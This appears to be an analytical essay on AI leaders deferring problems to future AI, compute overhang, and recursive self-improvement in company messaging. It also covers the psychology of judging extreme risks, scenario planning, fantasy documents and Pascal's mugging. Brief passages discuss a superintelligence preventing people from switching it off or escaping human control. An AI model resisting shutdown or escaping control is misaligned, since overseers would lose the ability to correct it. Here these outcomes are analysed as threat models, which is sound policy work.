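OpenAI's plan to have AI solve alignment included a team, a deadline and a promised budget. Technology executives have also pointed to future AI when asked how they would repay investors, limit carbon emissions or help people who lose their jobs, but they usually made far fewer concrete commitments.

Putting a problem off can be sensible. If a calculation would take ten years on today's computers, and computers double in speed every two years, someone who waits four years and then buys a new machine will finish after six and a half. But this works only because the improvement is predictable and the problem gets no worse in the meantime. When someone claims that future AI will solve a problem and neither condition is certain, three questions help to distinguish a plan from an excuse: does the claim change what the speaker does now,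 can anyone check it before the stakes are high, and who bears the consequences if it is wrong?

### A return for OpenAI's investors

In May 2019, soon after OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary, Sam Altman told an audience that the company had no revenue and no idea how it would earn any. He said that once the company had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to make its investors a return. People laughed, but he insisted that he meant it.

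Altman's answer was more reasonable than it sounds. A machine that could do most valuable work would be worth an enormous amount, and investors would have learned little from a 2019 sales forecast about whether OpenAI could build one. Altman was also open about the gamble, and investors could refuse it. But the answer let OpenAI avoid choosing a business, and nobody could have checked it until the company had spent the money. OpenAI never had to rely on the answer, because it found customers for ordinary subscriptions long before it had built such a system.

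In 2024 Altman told Stanford students that he didn't care whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year on the way to AGI, as long as it could pay its bills (Fortune, 2024). At that scale, AI companies need money from the public, who have less choice about taking the risk. In Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat*, Evan LeFlore of the campaign group Better Markets says that anyone with a broad index fund would probably own part of Anthropic within weeks of its listing, whether or not they chose to buy a share.

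### Schmidt's bet on the climate

On 1 October 2024, Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, spoke at an energy summit held by a think tank that, according to Disconnect, he funds to promote military use of AI. The interviewer asked whether the world could meet AI's demand for energy and still reach its climate goals. Schmidt replied that the world would miss them anyway "because we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", as ITPro reports. He expected high power bills to make companies more efficient, but TechSpot quotes him as saying that AI's "enormous needs" would swamp such savings.

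If governments are going to miss their emissions targets with or without AI, restricting it could give up a possible solution and still leave most of the problem. Suppose that expanding AI adds half a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for ten years, and then has a 20 per cent chance of cutting emissions by two billion tonnes a year for the next twenty. The expected cut is 8 billion tonnes, compared with 5 billion tonnes added, so expanding AI would be worth the risk.

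A government could constrain AI and still bet on its help, although Schmidt treated these as alternatives. Suppose a rule on clean power removes four-fifths of the extra emissions but delays AI's help by a year. The expected saving falls slightly, to 7.6 billion tonnes, while the extra emissions fall to 1 billion, so the net saving rises from 3 billion tonnes to 6.6 billion. With these invented figures, the rule would have to delay AI's help by more than ten years for Schmidt's unconstrained bet to save more.

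His premise also weakens his conclusion. If the world is too badly organised to use the solutions it has, it may also fail to use better ones. AI might design a cheaper battery, but people would still have to approve and build the factories and power lines.

Parts of the bet can be checked along the way. Elsayed-Ali (2025) notes that Google's and Microsoft's emissions have risen by 48 and 29 per cent, although both companies advertise their use of AI for sustainability. Schmidt did not say what shortfall in AI's savings, by what date, would lead him to support limits. Marcus points out in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies. If the bet fails, Schmidt may still have made money, and people exposed to floods and heat will suffer the harm.

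### Building early, while chips are scarce

OpenAI made a more careful case for going ahead in its 2023 plan for AGI. It wrote that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe, and that a gradual transition gives people time to adapt and write rules. Many at the company also thought that building AGI soon would make takeoff slower, because developers would have a smaller "compute overhang", a stock of chips they could suddenly put to use once they knew how to build a powerful AI.

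Suppose an AI researcher needs 1,000 chips to run, and the world has 100,000 suitable chips. Developers can run 100 copies and must wait for factories to make more chips before they can run more. If the stock of chips doubles every year and nobody builds the AI for ten years, developers will be able to run about 100,000 copies on the first day. In the growth model, with λ at one half, having a thousand times as many chips makes research start about 32 times as fast, so a first doubling that would have taken 12 months takes 11 days.

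*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that a moratorium on large training runs would enlarge the overhang, since chips would accumulate during the ban. It also argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, which is close to Amodei's reason for slowing down in 2026 rather than 2023. But it concedes that building early might not be the safest path even if it slows takeoff, because the extra years of preparation that developers give up might have reduced the danger more.

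By early 2024 Altman was seeking money for a vast expansion of chip manufacturing. If building early was safe because chips were scarce, he was trying to end that scarcity. OpenAI's defenders could answer that only idle chips create an overhang, and that developers use new chips as soon as they can get them. But a company can switch chips from serving customers to automated research almost overnight, so chips already in use can create an overhang too.

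OpenAI's products also helped to pay for more chips. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, according to figures in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), which treats ChatGPT as the simplest explanation. The argument for building AI early, while chips are scarce, assumes that the supply of chips will grow at much the same rate whatever AI developers do. But if a successful product brings in money for more chips, building early shortens the period of scarcity.

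The argument also allowed OpenAI to go fast immediately and be careful later. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares this to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. OpenAI did write that leading developers might "at some point" need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models, but it set no threshold for doing so. It paused some training in September 2026, which is more than the comparison would suggest, although security incidents prompted the pause. If the argument is wrong, takeoff will come earlier without being slower, and the whole world will face a risk that only the developers chose.

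### "The Gentle Singularity"

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that takeoff had already started. As Fortune (2025) explained, he meant that researchers were using AI to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He did not claim that AI was improving itself without people. He thought this use of AI might eventually allow a decade's research in a year, or even a month.

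Altman expected people to find all this "impressive but manageable", and he said that in the 2030s they would still love their families and swim in lakes. He argued that exponential progress always looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back, but that it is one smooth curve. Hundreds of millions of people had quickly become used to ChatGPT, which was some evidence for his view.

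The comparison with an exponential curve works only if each doubling takes the same time. In the accelerating case of the growth model, the first doubling takes 12 months and the tenth takes about three and a half. That curve is smooth too, but people have less and less time to adapt to each change. RSI could produce this kind of curve if it advanced beyond its early stage, which undermines the reassurance Altman drew from the curve's shape.

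He acknowledged that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but argued that the world would become rich so quickly that governments could consider policies they never could before. He also pointed to how people found new work after the industrial revolution. Even if he is right about the wealth, somebody who loses a job in 2027 needs an income that year. In Britain, workers' wages lagged behind output for decades during industrialisation. If the new policies come late or not at all, the workers who lose their jobs will bear the losses.

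In an essay, Altman proposed that developers solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. But the essay is weak evidence that OpenAI was following this order, because the company was already selling its strongest models and had disbanded its Superalignment team 13 months earlier.

Some of Altman's predictions were easy to check. He expected 2026 to bring systems that could find new insights, and *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes the stir among mathematicians over an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known open problems. That supports his view of what AI can do, but nobody can check whether people will cope with superintelligence until they have to. Altman later sounded less sure, writing in November 2026 that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than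 build it in a way that gave up human control.

### Self-improvement as a selling point

Critics have long suspected that AI companies talk about dangerous future systems because it makes their products look powerful. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes an example from June 2026, when, within two weeks, the two leading developers both published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public.

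Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November was the largest in history. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks, published what it called the MisAnthropic statement. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports at least 80 signatories. They accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". The physicist Max Tegmark said Anthropic was boasting to investors about recursive self-improvement as a "competitive advantage".

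The prospectus supports him on this point. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, says the prospectus also contained some of the most extreme risk factors in history. These are weaker evidence of salesmanship because, as Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out, securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong. Anthropic had more choice about whether to present self-improvement as an advantage.

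It is harder to tell whether the scenario raised the share price. Anthropic had hoped for $70 to $78 a share and got $83. Its founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion. But WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) also reports that revenue in the first half of the year had grown by 1,300 per cent, to $16.3 billion, which would have attracted investors even without the scenario.

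The statement had an unusual mix of supporters. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), they included the psychologist Steven Pinker, two Nobel laureates, a co-founder of the rival developer xAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development. They can't all have wanted Anthropic to slow down, but they all objected to its reputation for safety. Exame notes that they were judging the company's conduct rather than testing its models.

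Anthropic can reply that a company interested only in promotion would not have delayed a training run, and OpenAI can say the same about its September pause. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that systems were safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The delays are good evidence that the companies' leaders believe at least some of their warnings, though people can still profit from warnings they believe.

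### Whether stories of catastrophe distract people

A company could use the prospect of recursive self-improvement to attract investors without making anyone care less about the harm AI already does, so the claim that it distracts people from present harm needs separate evidence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes this claim about Anthropic. She argues that from its first safety policy, the company concentrated on possible future catastrophes and neglected harm from present systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have already misused Anthropic's model Claude for fraud.

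Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for most steps in the general argument that talk of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction, draws attention away from present harms. According to the argument, such talk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to direct discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs may exist. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

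Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of AI's existential risks draws public attention away from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to a control group that saw no headlines or to read five news headlines with opening text about existential risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the result. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

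The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings of *immediate* harms, compared with the control group. The last column gives the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, which they had registered in advance. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, three or four would pass by luck even if none were true.

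| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability, 1–5 scale | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability, 1–5 scale | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If reading about catastrophe distracted people from immediate harms, the changes should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly misses the cut-off for statistical significance. It deserves some attention, but the larger third study did not reproduce it. In the clearest result, people in the first study who had read about extinction thought AI slightly *more* capable of causing immediate harm. Participants in the third study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

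These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a frightening story makes people worry less about other problems. But they measured ratings after one brief exposure, not the effect of years of coverage. Participants also didn't have to choose between the two kinds of risk. They could rate both as serious, but a legislature has time for only so many bills and a safety team for only so many tests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the effects on funding, regulation and institutional agendas as an open question. Khlaaf's complaint about Anthropic's policy concerns this kind of choice between risks, so the experiments cannot settle it.

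They also tested warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe, whereas Schmidt and Altman reassured people that future AI would help. Such reassurance might reduce concern about present problems even if warnings do not. Hoes and Gilardi included a group that read about AI's benefits, but their test of distraction focuses on the frightening headlines.

### Calling the scenario science fiction

People can also avoid planning by declaring that a scenario is too fanciful to discuss. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and the *Washington Post* described the danger as "purely hypothetical". *Big bang, low bar* cites both in reply to such critics. Every disaster is hypothetical before it happens, including the floods that hospitals hold drills for, so calling an AI danger hypothetical is not by itself a reason against planning for it.

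Another way to dismiss the scenario is to assume that somebody will intervene in time. Schmidt wondered in 2016, when asked about AI causing human extinction, whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. In 2019, Pinker simply advised against building a dangerous machine. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence might prevent people from switching it off, so the useful opportunities to intervene come before anyone builds it. Pinker's advice is therefore better than Schmidt's, but somebody still has to recognise the dangerous machine in advance and have the authority to stop it. Pinker signed the 2026 statement, which was a small step towards applying his advice.

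El Louadi makes a fuller case against the scenario in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025). He found "exactly zero instances" of the intelligence explosion Good had described sixty years earlier. He reported that no system had improved itself for long without human help, and that progress had followed smooth trends without sudden acceleration. He concluded that talk of existential risk mainly distracts from surveillance, job losses and the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

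Part of this had held up a year later. No company had shown full RSI, and people still set the goals of OpenAI's research intern. But METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, which contradicts the claim that there was no acceleration to explain. El Louadi had allowed for this, writing that his data did not "rule out future acceleration". He also asked for evidence that others could replicate. METR's report, which had its most informative parts removed, does not provide it.

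His own evidence was weaker than it looked even in 2025. He calculated the smooth line of AI progress in one graph from the growth of computing power, using a formula that assumes a smooth relationship. The graph therefore could not have shown the effect of better algorithms designed by AI. Another graph compares rising research spending with shrinking gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains must shrink as models approach the top. A 3.6-point rise from 90 per cent removes 36 per cent of a model's errors, more than the 29 per cent removed by a 16.1-point rise from 45 per cent.

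Sixty years without an intelligence explosion is weak evidence against one. For nearly all of that time, no machine could do useful AI research, so both believers and sceptics would have expected no explosion. Its absence became informative only when AI started to help build its successors.

El Louadi also argued that nobody can design rules for a system that does not yet exist. The proposals of 2026 are a practical answer, since a regulator can require companies to report on automated research, or to wait before using each new model, without knowing what superintelligence would be like. Such planning also does not have to compete with his own priorities. If RSI gave one company a decisive lead, it would concentrate power even further, and the reports that could help regulators see this coming would also show how much of the world's computing power each company controls.

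## How people judge and plan for extreme outcomes they have never seen

Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so anyone who plans for one has to judge it from stories, comparisons and calculations. Psychologists have studied how people judge floods, elections, gambles and the end of humanity. They have found that people can overrate a danger because somebody described it vividly, or underrate it because nothing like it has happened to them. None of the main experiments used an RSI scenario, so applying their results to one takes some care.

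### Imagining an event and adding a cause

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a champion college football team having a good or a bad season. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted. Also asking students to explain the imagined event made no difference. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely once people find it easy to picture.

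By this account, reading *AI 2027* should make its events seem more likely, whether or not its arguments are good. The effect could be stronger than in Carroll's experiments, because his students could correct their estimates using polls and past seasons. Reading the scenario could also make its events seem less likely. In 1985 the psychologist Steven Sherman and colleagues found that people who tried to imagine catching a disease with hard-to-picture symptoms thought it *less* likely afterwards. A reader who tries and fails to picture a superintelligence may dismiss the whole scenario, even though being hard to picture is a poor reason to think it won't happen.

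Detail can mislead even professionals. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 Canadian students and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul to estimate the chances of events in the following year. Most of the people at the congress worked as forecasters or planners, and many had used scenarios in their work. Each person saw either an outcome alone or the same outcome with a possible cause. The table gives the geometric means of their estimates.

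| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes such a flood: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland and they suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

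Every estimate on the right should be lower than the one beside it, because the longer story can't happen without the shorter one. But the forecasters who read the version that included Poland gave an estimate more than three times as high as those who read the version without it. Each person saw only one version, so nobody knowingly rated the longer story as more likely. People who read a single scenario also have no shorter version to compare it with.

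Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. They also warned that people overestimate the chance that a plan made of several likely steps will succeed, when it could fail in many individually unlikely ways. This bias favours reassuring stories as much as frightening ones. A plan in which each generation of AI safely aligns the next is a chain of likely steps, so people will probably think it safer than it is.

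Two changes to how the question was asked reduced the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent of respondents gave the second group the higher figure, even though it is part of the first. The share fell to 31 per cent when respondents first estimated how many men were over 55, to 25 per cent when the question concerned 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11 per cent with both changes. A planner could similarly ask officials to picture 100 possible futures, count those in which AI automates its own research by 2030, and then count how many of these also include a stolen model or a secret Chinese programme.

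### Strong feelings and small probabilities

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that people are less sensitive to differences in probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. In one experiment, participants said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of receiving a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical participant would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99 per cent chance of the loss as to avoid a 1 per cent chance. For the shock, Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) report in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that the typical participant would pay $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance and $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1 per cent chance should be worth about 10 cents, so people offered roughly 70 times too much.

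Zeckhauser and Sunstein ran a similar experiment on arsenic in drinking water with Harvard law students. When the cancer risk was described plainly, the students would pay an average of $241 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and $59 to remove a risk of 1 in a million. When the description mentioned cancer eating away at the internal organs, the averages were $250 and $211. The groups had only 13 to 20 students each, but *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) again found no difference between the prices people put on a 1 per cent and a 100 per cent chance of a shock.

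These people only imagined the shocks. *A shocking experiment* (2007) gave people real ones and found that they weighted probabilities much as people do when money is at stake. Strong feelings may therefore distort what people say about a danger more than what they choose when they face it. That distortion may still affect decisions about RSI, because legislators and voters can only imagine the outcome.

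If the finding does carry over, a person frightened by the thought of human extinction might support the same policy at a 1 per cent risk as at a 50 per cent risk. They would give up too much to remove a tiny risk, but would also undervalue a measure that reduced a large risk without removing it. Zeckhauser and Sunstein mention this second mistake only in a footnote, but it could matter more for AI, because no proposal to slow development promises to remove the danger altogether.

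### Learning from description and from experience

People respond differently to a rare event when they learn about it from experience than when they read its odds. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 Israeli students to choose between gambles. Half read the odds, while the other half saw two unlabelled buttons and drew one result with each press. They could press the buttons as often as they liked before choosing one to play for real money.

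In one choice, students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of those who learned by pressing buttons. The rare outcome also had less influence on the students who pressed buttons when the choice involved gains. When the options were a 2.5 per cent chance of winning 32 points and a 25 per cent chance of winning 3, 64 per cent of those who read the odds chose the 2.5 per cent chance, but only 12 per cent of those who pressed buttons did.

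Small samples were a large part of the reason. The typical student pressed the buttons about 15 times, or seven times per button, and 78 per cent saw the rare result less often than its true odds implied. Others have argued that unlucky sampling explains the whole difference. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even after accounting for unlucky sampling. The dispute matters little for planners, since no one has ever experienced an intelligence explosion.

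A serious danger can go unnoticed for years because accidents are rare. If an accident has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, there is a 74 per cent chance that 30 years will pass without one. An AI company that has released a dozen models without disaster has a similarly limited record to learn from. Its staff may feel safer with every release, while a minister who reads a written warning about the next one may give the danger too much weight, even if they all know the same facts.

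Yet in interviews by Field and colleagues, company researchers took the scenario more seriously than academics did. They have watched AI take over more of their own work, so the early part of the scenario is familiar to them, but this gives them no experience of a catastrophe.

### How bad extinction would be

A plan also depends on how bad people think the worst outcome would be. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction rules out all future generations, but he expected most people to disagree.

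Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* with 1,251 British participants and then 855 Americans. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Other groups answered altered versions of the question. The table shows how many thought the second difference was greater, which means they regarded extinction as uniquely bad.

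| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| With a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Most people seem to think first of the victims, and by that standard a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people is already most of the way to the worst outcome. Fewer do so when the deaths are less distressing or when they are reminded of the future. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people who reflected more carefully might come to agree with Parfit. But the reminder also gave participants a hint of the answer the researchers had in mind, and people can reflect carefully and still care most about those who are already alive.

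The survey did not specify the kind of catastrophe, so its results apply to AI only if people judge extinction caused by AI the same way they judge extinction in general. Of 28 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause and who ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 thought extinction was uniquely bad without being prompted. This matters for AI policy because people like them have written many of the plans for an intelligence explosion, and they need to persuade a public that starts from different values.

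In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked American and Chinese participants how likely humans were to go extinct this century. They named advanced AI as one possible cause, alongside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. The median estimate was 5 per cent among Americans and 15 per cent among Chinese participants. They also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, and the median answers were 30 and 40 per cent. Americans who ranked eight social issues put preventing extinction sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

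Participants did care about preventing extinction. In another group of Americans, the median answer was that the world should spend 11 per cent of its income on reducing the risk, roughly what it spends on health care. But arguments hardly changed their priorities. When Coleman and colleagues asked first about a risk to a city of a million people, the probability of human extinction that participants required fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but they gave preventing it no higher priority against other issues. A 10- to 15-minute lesson in multiplying probabilities by stakes also left priorities unchanged, and it lowered participants' median estimate of the risk from 12 to 5 per cent. Publishing a higher probability of disaster is therefore unlikely, by itself, to win much support for pacing AI.

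### Scenario planning from Kahn to Shell

Planners used scenarios for decades before these experiments. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, made his name by describing nuclear wars in detail when many people thought nobody could usefully plan for one. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he tabulated possible outcomes for the United States, from 2 million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. He called them "tragic but distinguishable". If the outcomes differ that much, decisions about shelters, warning systems and when to stop fighting still matter after a war has begun.

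Kahn used scenarios to make planners follow events step by step and notice where someone would have to make a decision. His critics thought that talking calmly about surviving a nuclear war made one more likely, much as a story about an AI race can encourage racing. His estimates of how long a country would take to recover were also guesses, since no country had recovered from such a war, and printing them in a table made them look like measurements.

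The oil company Shell adapted the method for business. Pierre Wack, who led the work in the early 1970s, later wrote that Shell's first scenarios failed because they only combined obvious uncertainties, such as high or low oil prices, which managers couldn't use. His team then separated what was already bound to happen from what was still open. Wack compared events already bound to happen to a flood on the Ganges, which people downstream can be certain will arrive within days of heavy rain upriver. Demand for oil was rising, and the producing countries had little reason to keep increasing output to earn money they couldn't spend. The team told managers that their usual forecast of cheap, plentiful oil would need several miracles to come true.

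Oil prices roughly quadrupled between October 1973 and January 1974, and by Wack's account Shell's managers understood the change sooner than their rivals did. The case is famous but not conclusive, because Wack was judging his own work and a company that publishes scenarios for decades will sometimes be right. His method still suggests how to plan for RSI. A planner can take it as given that developers are trying to automate their research and that new laws take years, and use alternative scenarios only for what is still uncertain, especially how strong the feedback loop is.

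Considering several scenarios may not reduce overconfidence as reliably as consultants often claim. Paul Schoemaker found in 1993 that business students who had worked with several scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which is usually an improvement because people's ranges tend to be too narrow. He thought the method counters overconfidence with another bias, because vivid stories make neglected possibilities seem more likely. But Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) found that seeing several scenarios did not consistently change how confident professionals were when judging long-term investments. It did make them favour flexible investments, which could be more useful than a change in confidence.

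Scenarios can also replace one error with another by making outcomes seem too likely. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through detailed stories about the futures of Canada and Japan. Each story raised the probability an expert gave to its outcome, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 per cent. The open-minded experts, who usually forecast best, were affected most. A simple safeguard is to have participants divide 100 points among all the scenarios, including "none of these".

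### Fantasy documents

A plan can also give people confidence that they shouldn't have. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans for controlling disasters that nobody knows how to control. An organisation may need such a plan to get a licence or calm the public, even if it could never carry the plan out. The planners often believe what they write.

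One of Clarke's cases is the plan for oil spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska. Alyeska, the consortium that ran the oil terminal there, had described how it would respond to a spill of 200,000 barrels, and estimated that a spill that large would happen about once in 241 years. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled roughly 260,000 barrels. The plan called for equipment to reach a spill within about five hours, but it took more than twelve because the barge meant to carry it was out of service. Crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

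Better maintenance would have helped, but Clarke has a more basic objection to the plan. Nobody had ever cleaned up most of a spill that large in open water. The planners extrapolated from what crews could do with small spills by multiplying the booms, skimmers and boats, as if a large spill were many small ones. Clarke finds the same reasoning in other plans. For example, planners treated evacuation after a nuclear accident as a heavier version of ordinary traffic. The comparison with something familiar is reassuring, and nobody tests whether it is accurate.

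His cases suggest how to recognise a fantasy document. Its claims of success are based on experience with much smaller events. It relies on equipment, staff or cooperation that nobody has secured, and nobody has rehearsed it at anything near full scale. It is written mainly for regulators, investors or the public, and the people who would have to carry it out may hardly know it. It also doesn't specify what result would show that it had failed.

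OpenAI's Superalignment plan has some of these features, such as relying on computing power that the company never supplied. But the team proposed tests that could have shown its methods failing, whereas Alyeska's planners proposed none for a large spill. A promise to halt development at a capability threshold is harder to classify until somebody has to keep it. OpenAI's September pause is some evidence that it can stop its agents when it chooses. A company could provide more evidence with an unannounced drill in which staff have to shut down every research agent within an hour while an outsider times them.

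### When a small risk is worth paying for

Someone who can't say how likely a catastrophe is may still be able to decide whether to guard against it. Suppose a measure costs 0.02 units and halves the risk of losing 100 units. If the original risk is *p*, the measure saves 50*p* units on average. That exceeds its cost when *p* is above 0.04 per cent, or 1 in 2,500, so the measure is worthwhile whether the risk is 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

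The assumed loss largely determines this result, as the table shows for the same measure.

| Loss | Risk above which the measure pays |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 4% |
| 10 units | 0.4% |
| 100 units | 0.04% |
| 10,000 units | 0.0004% |
| 1 million units | 0.000004% |

The disagreement that Schubert and colleagues found therefore greatly affects this calculation. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose estimate they quote, thinks the future could hold at least 10^16 human lives. If 100 units represent the loss of the roughly eight billion people now alive, counting those future lives equally raises the loss more than a millionfold. The measure is then worth taking at a risk of about one in three billion. Two officials with identical beliefs about AI could disagree about whether to take it if only one of them counts future people.

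The threshold also depends on how well the measure works. If it cuts the risk by a hundredth instead of a half, the threshold rises from 0.04 to 2 per cent. The measure might even increase the risk, for example if a pause hands the lead to a more reckless developer, and knowing whether it would is more important when the stakes are greater. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of halving the risk and a 40 per cent chance of increasing it by half. On average it then removes only a tenth of the risk, and the threshold is 0.2 per cent. If the chances were equal, the measure would not reduce the risk on average, so it would never be worthwhile, however large the loss.

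### Pascal's mugging

If there is no limit to how large a loss can be, an expected-value calculation seems to justify almost anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom later wrote it up as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more than it contains. Pascal doesn't believe him, but suppose the wallet holds 10 coins and Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at one in a quadrillion. The calculation then favors handing over the wallet if the mugger promises more than 10 quadrillion coins' worth of happiness. To justify keeping it, Pascal has to reject the calculation or some part of it.

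Critics of planning for an intelligence explosion object that its advocates use the reasoning of Pascal's mugging, multiplying a speculative probability by an enormous loss and demanding action on that basis. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure every disease and fill the galaxy with happy people could also use this arithmetic to justify racing ahead and dismissing any ordinary harm.

One reply is to ignore probabilities below some limit, but the limit is arbitrary, and many ignored risks can add up to a serious one. A laboratory that ignored anything below 1 in 10,000 would ignore a daily accident risk of 1 in 20,000, even though that risk adds up to about a 17 per cent chance of an accident over ten years. Another reply is to put a ceiling on how much any outcome can count. The mugger then can't make up for a tiny probability by promising ever more, but above the ceiling, a disaster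 that kills a trillion people counts no more than one that kills ten billion.

Robin Hanson suggested that the probability of a Pascal's mugger keeping his promise should fall as the promise grows, because very few people can ever decide the fate of enormous numbers of others. Holden Karnofsky similarly argued in 2011 that an extreme estimate based on little evidence deserves a heavy discount. Both replies let a planner keep using expected value and still refuse the mugger. Karnofsky's is also a practical rule for AI policy, because it gives more weight to a measured speed-up in research than to an estimate of how many people might live in other galaxies.

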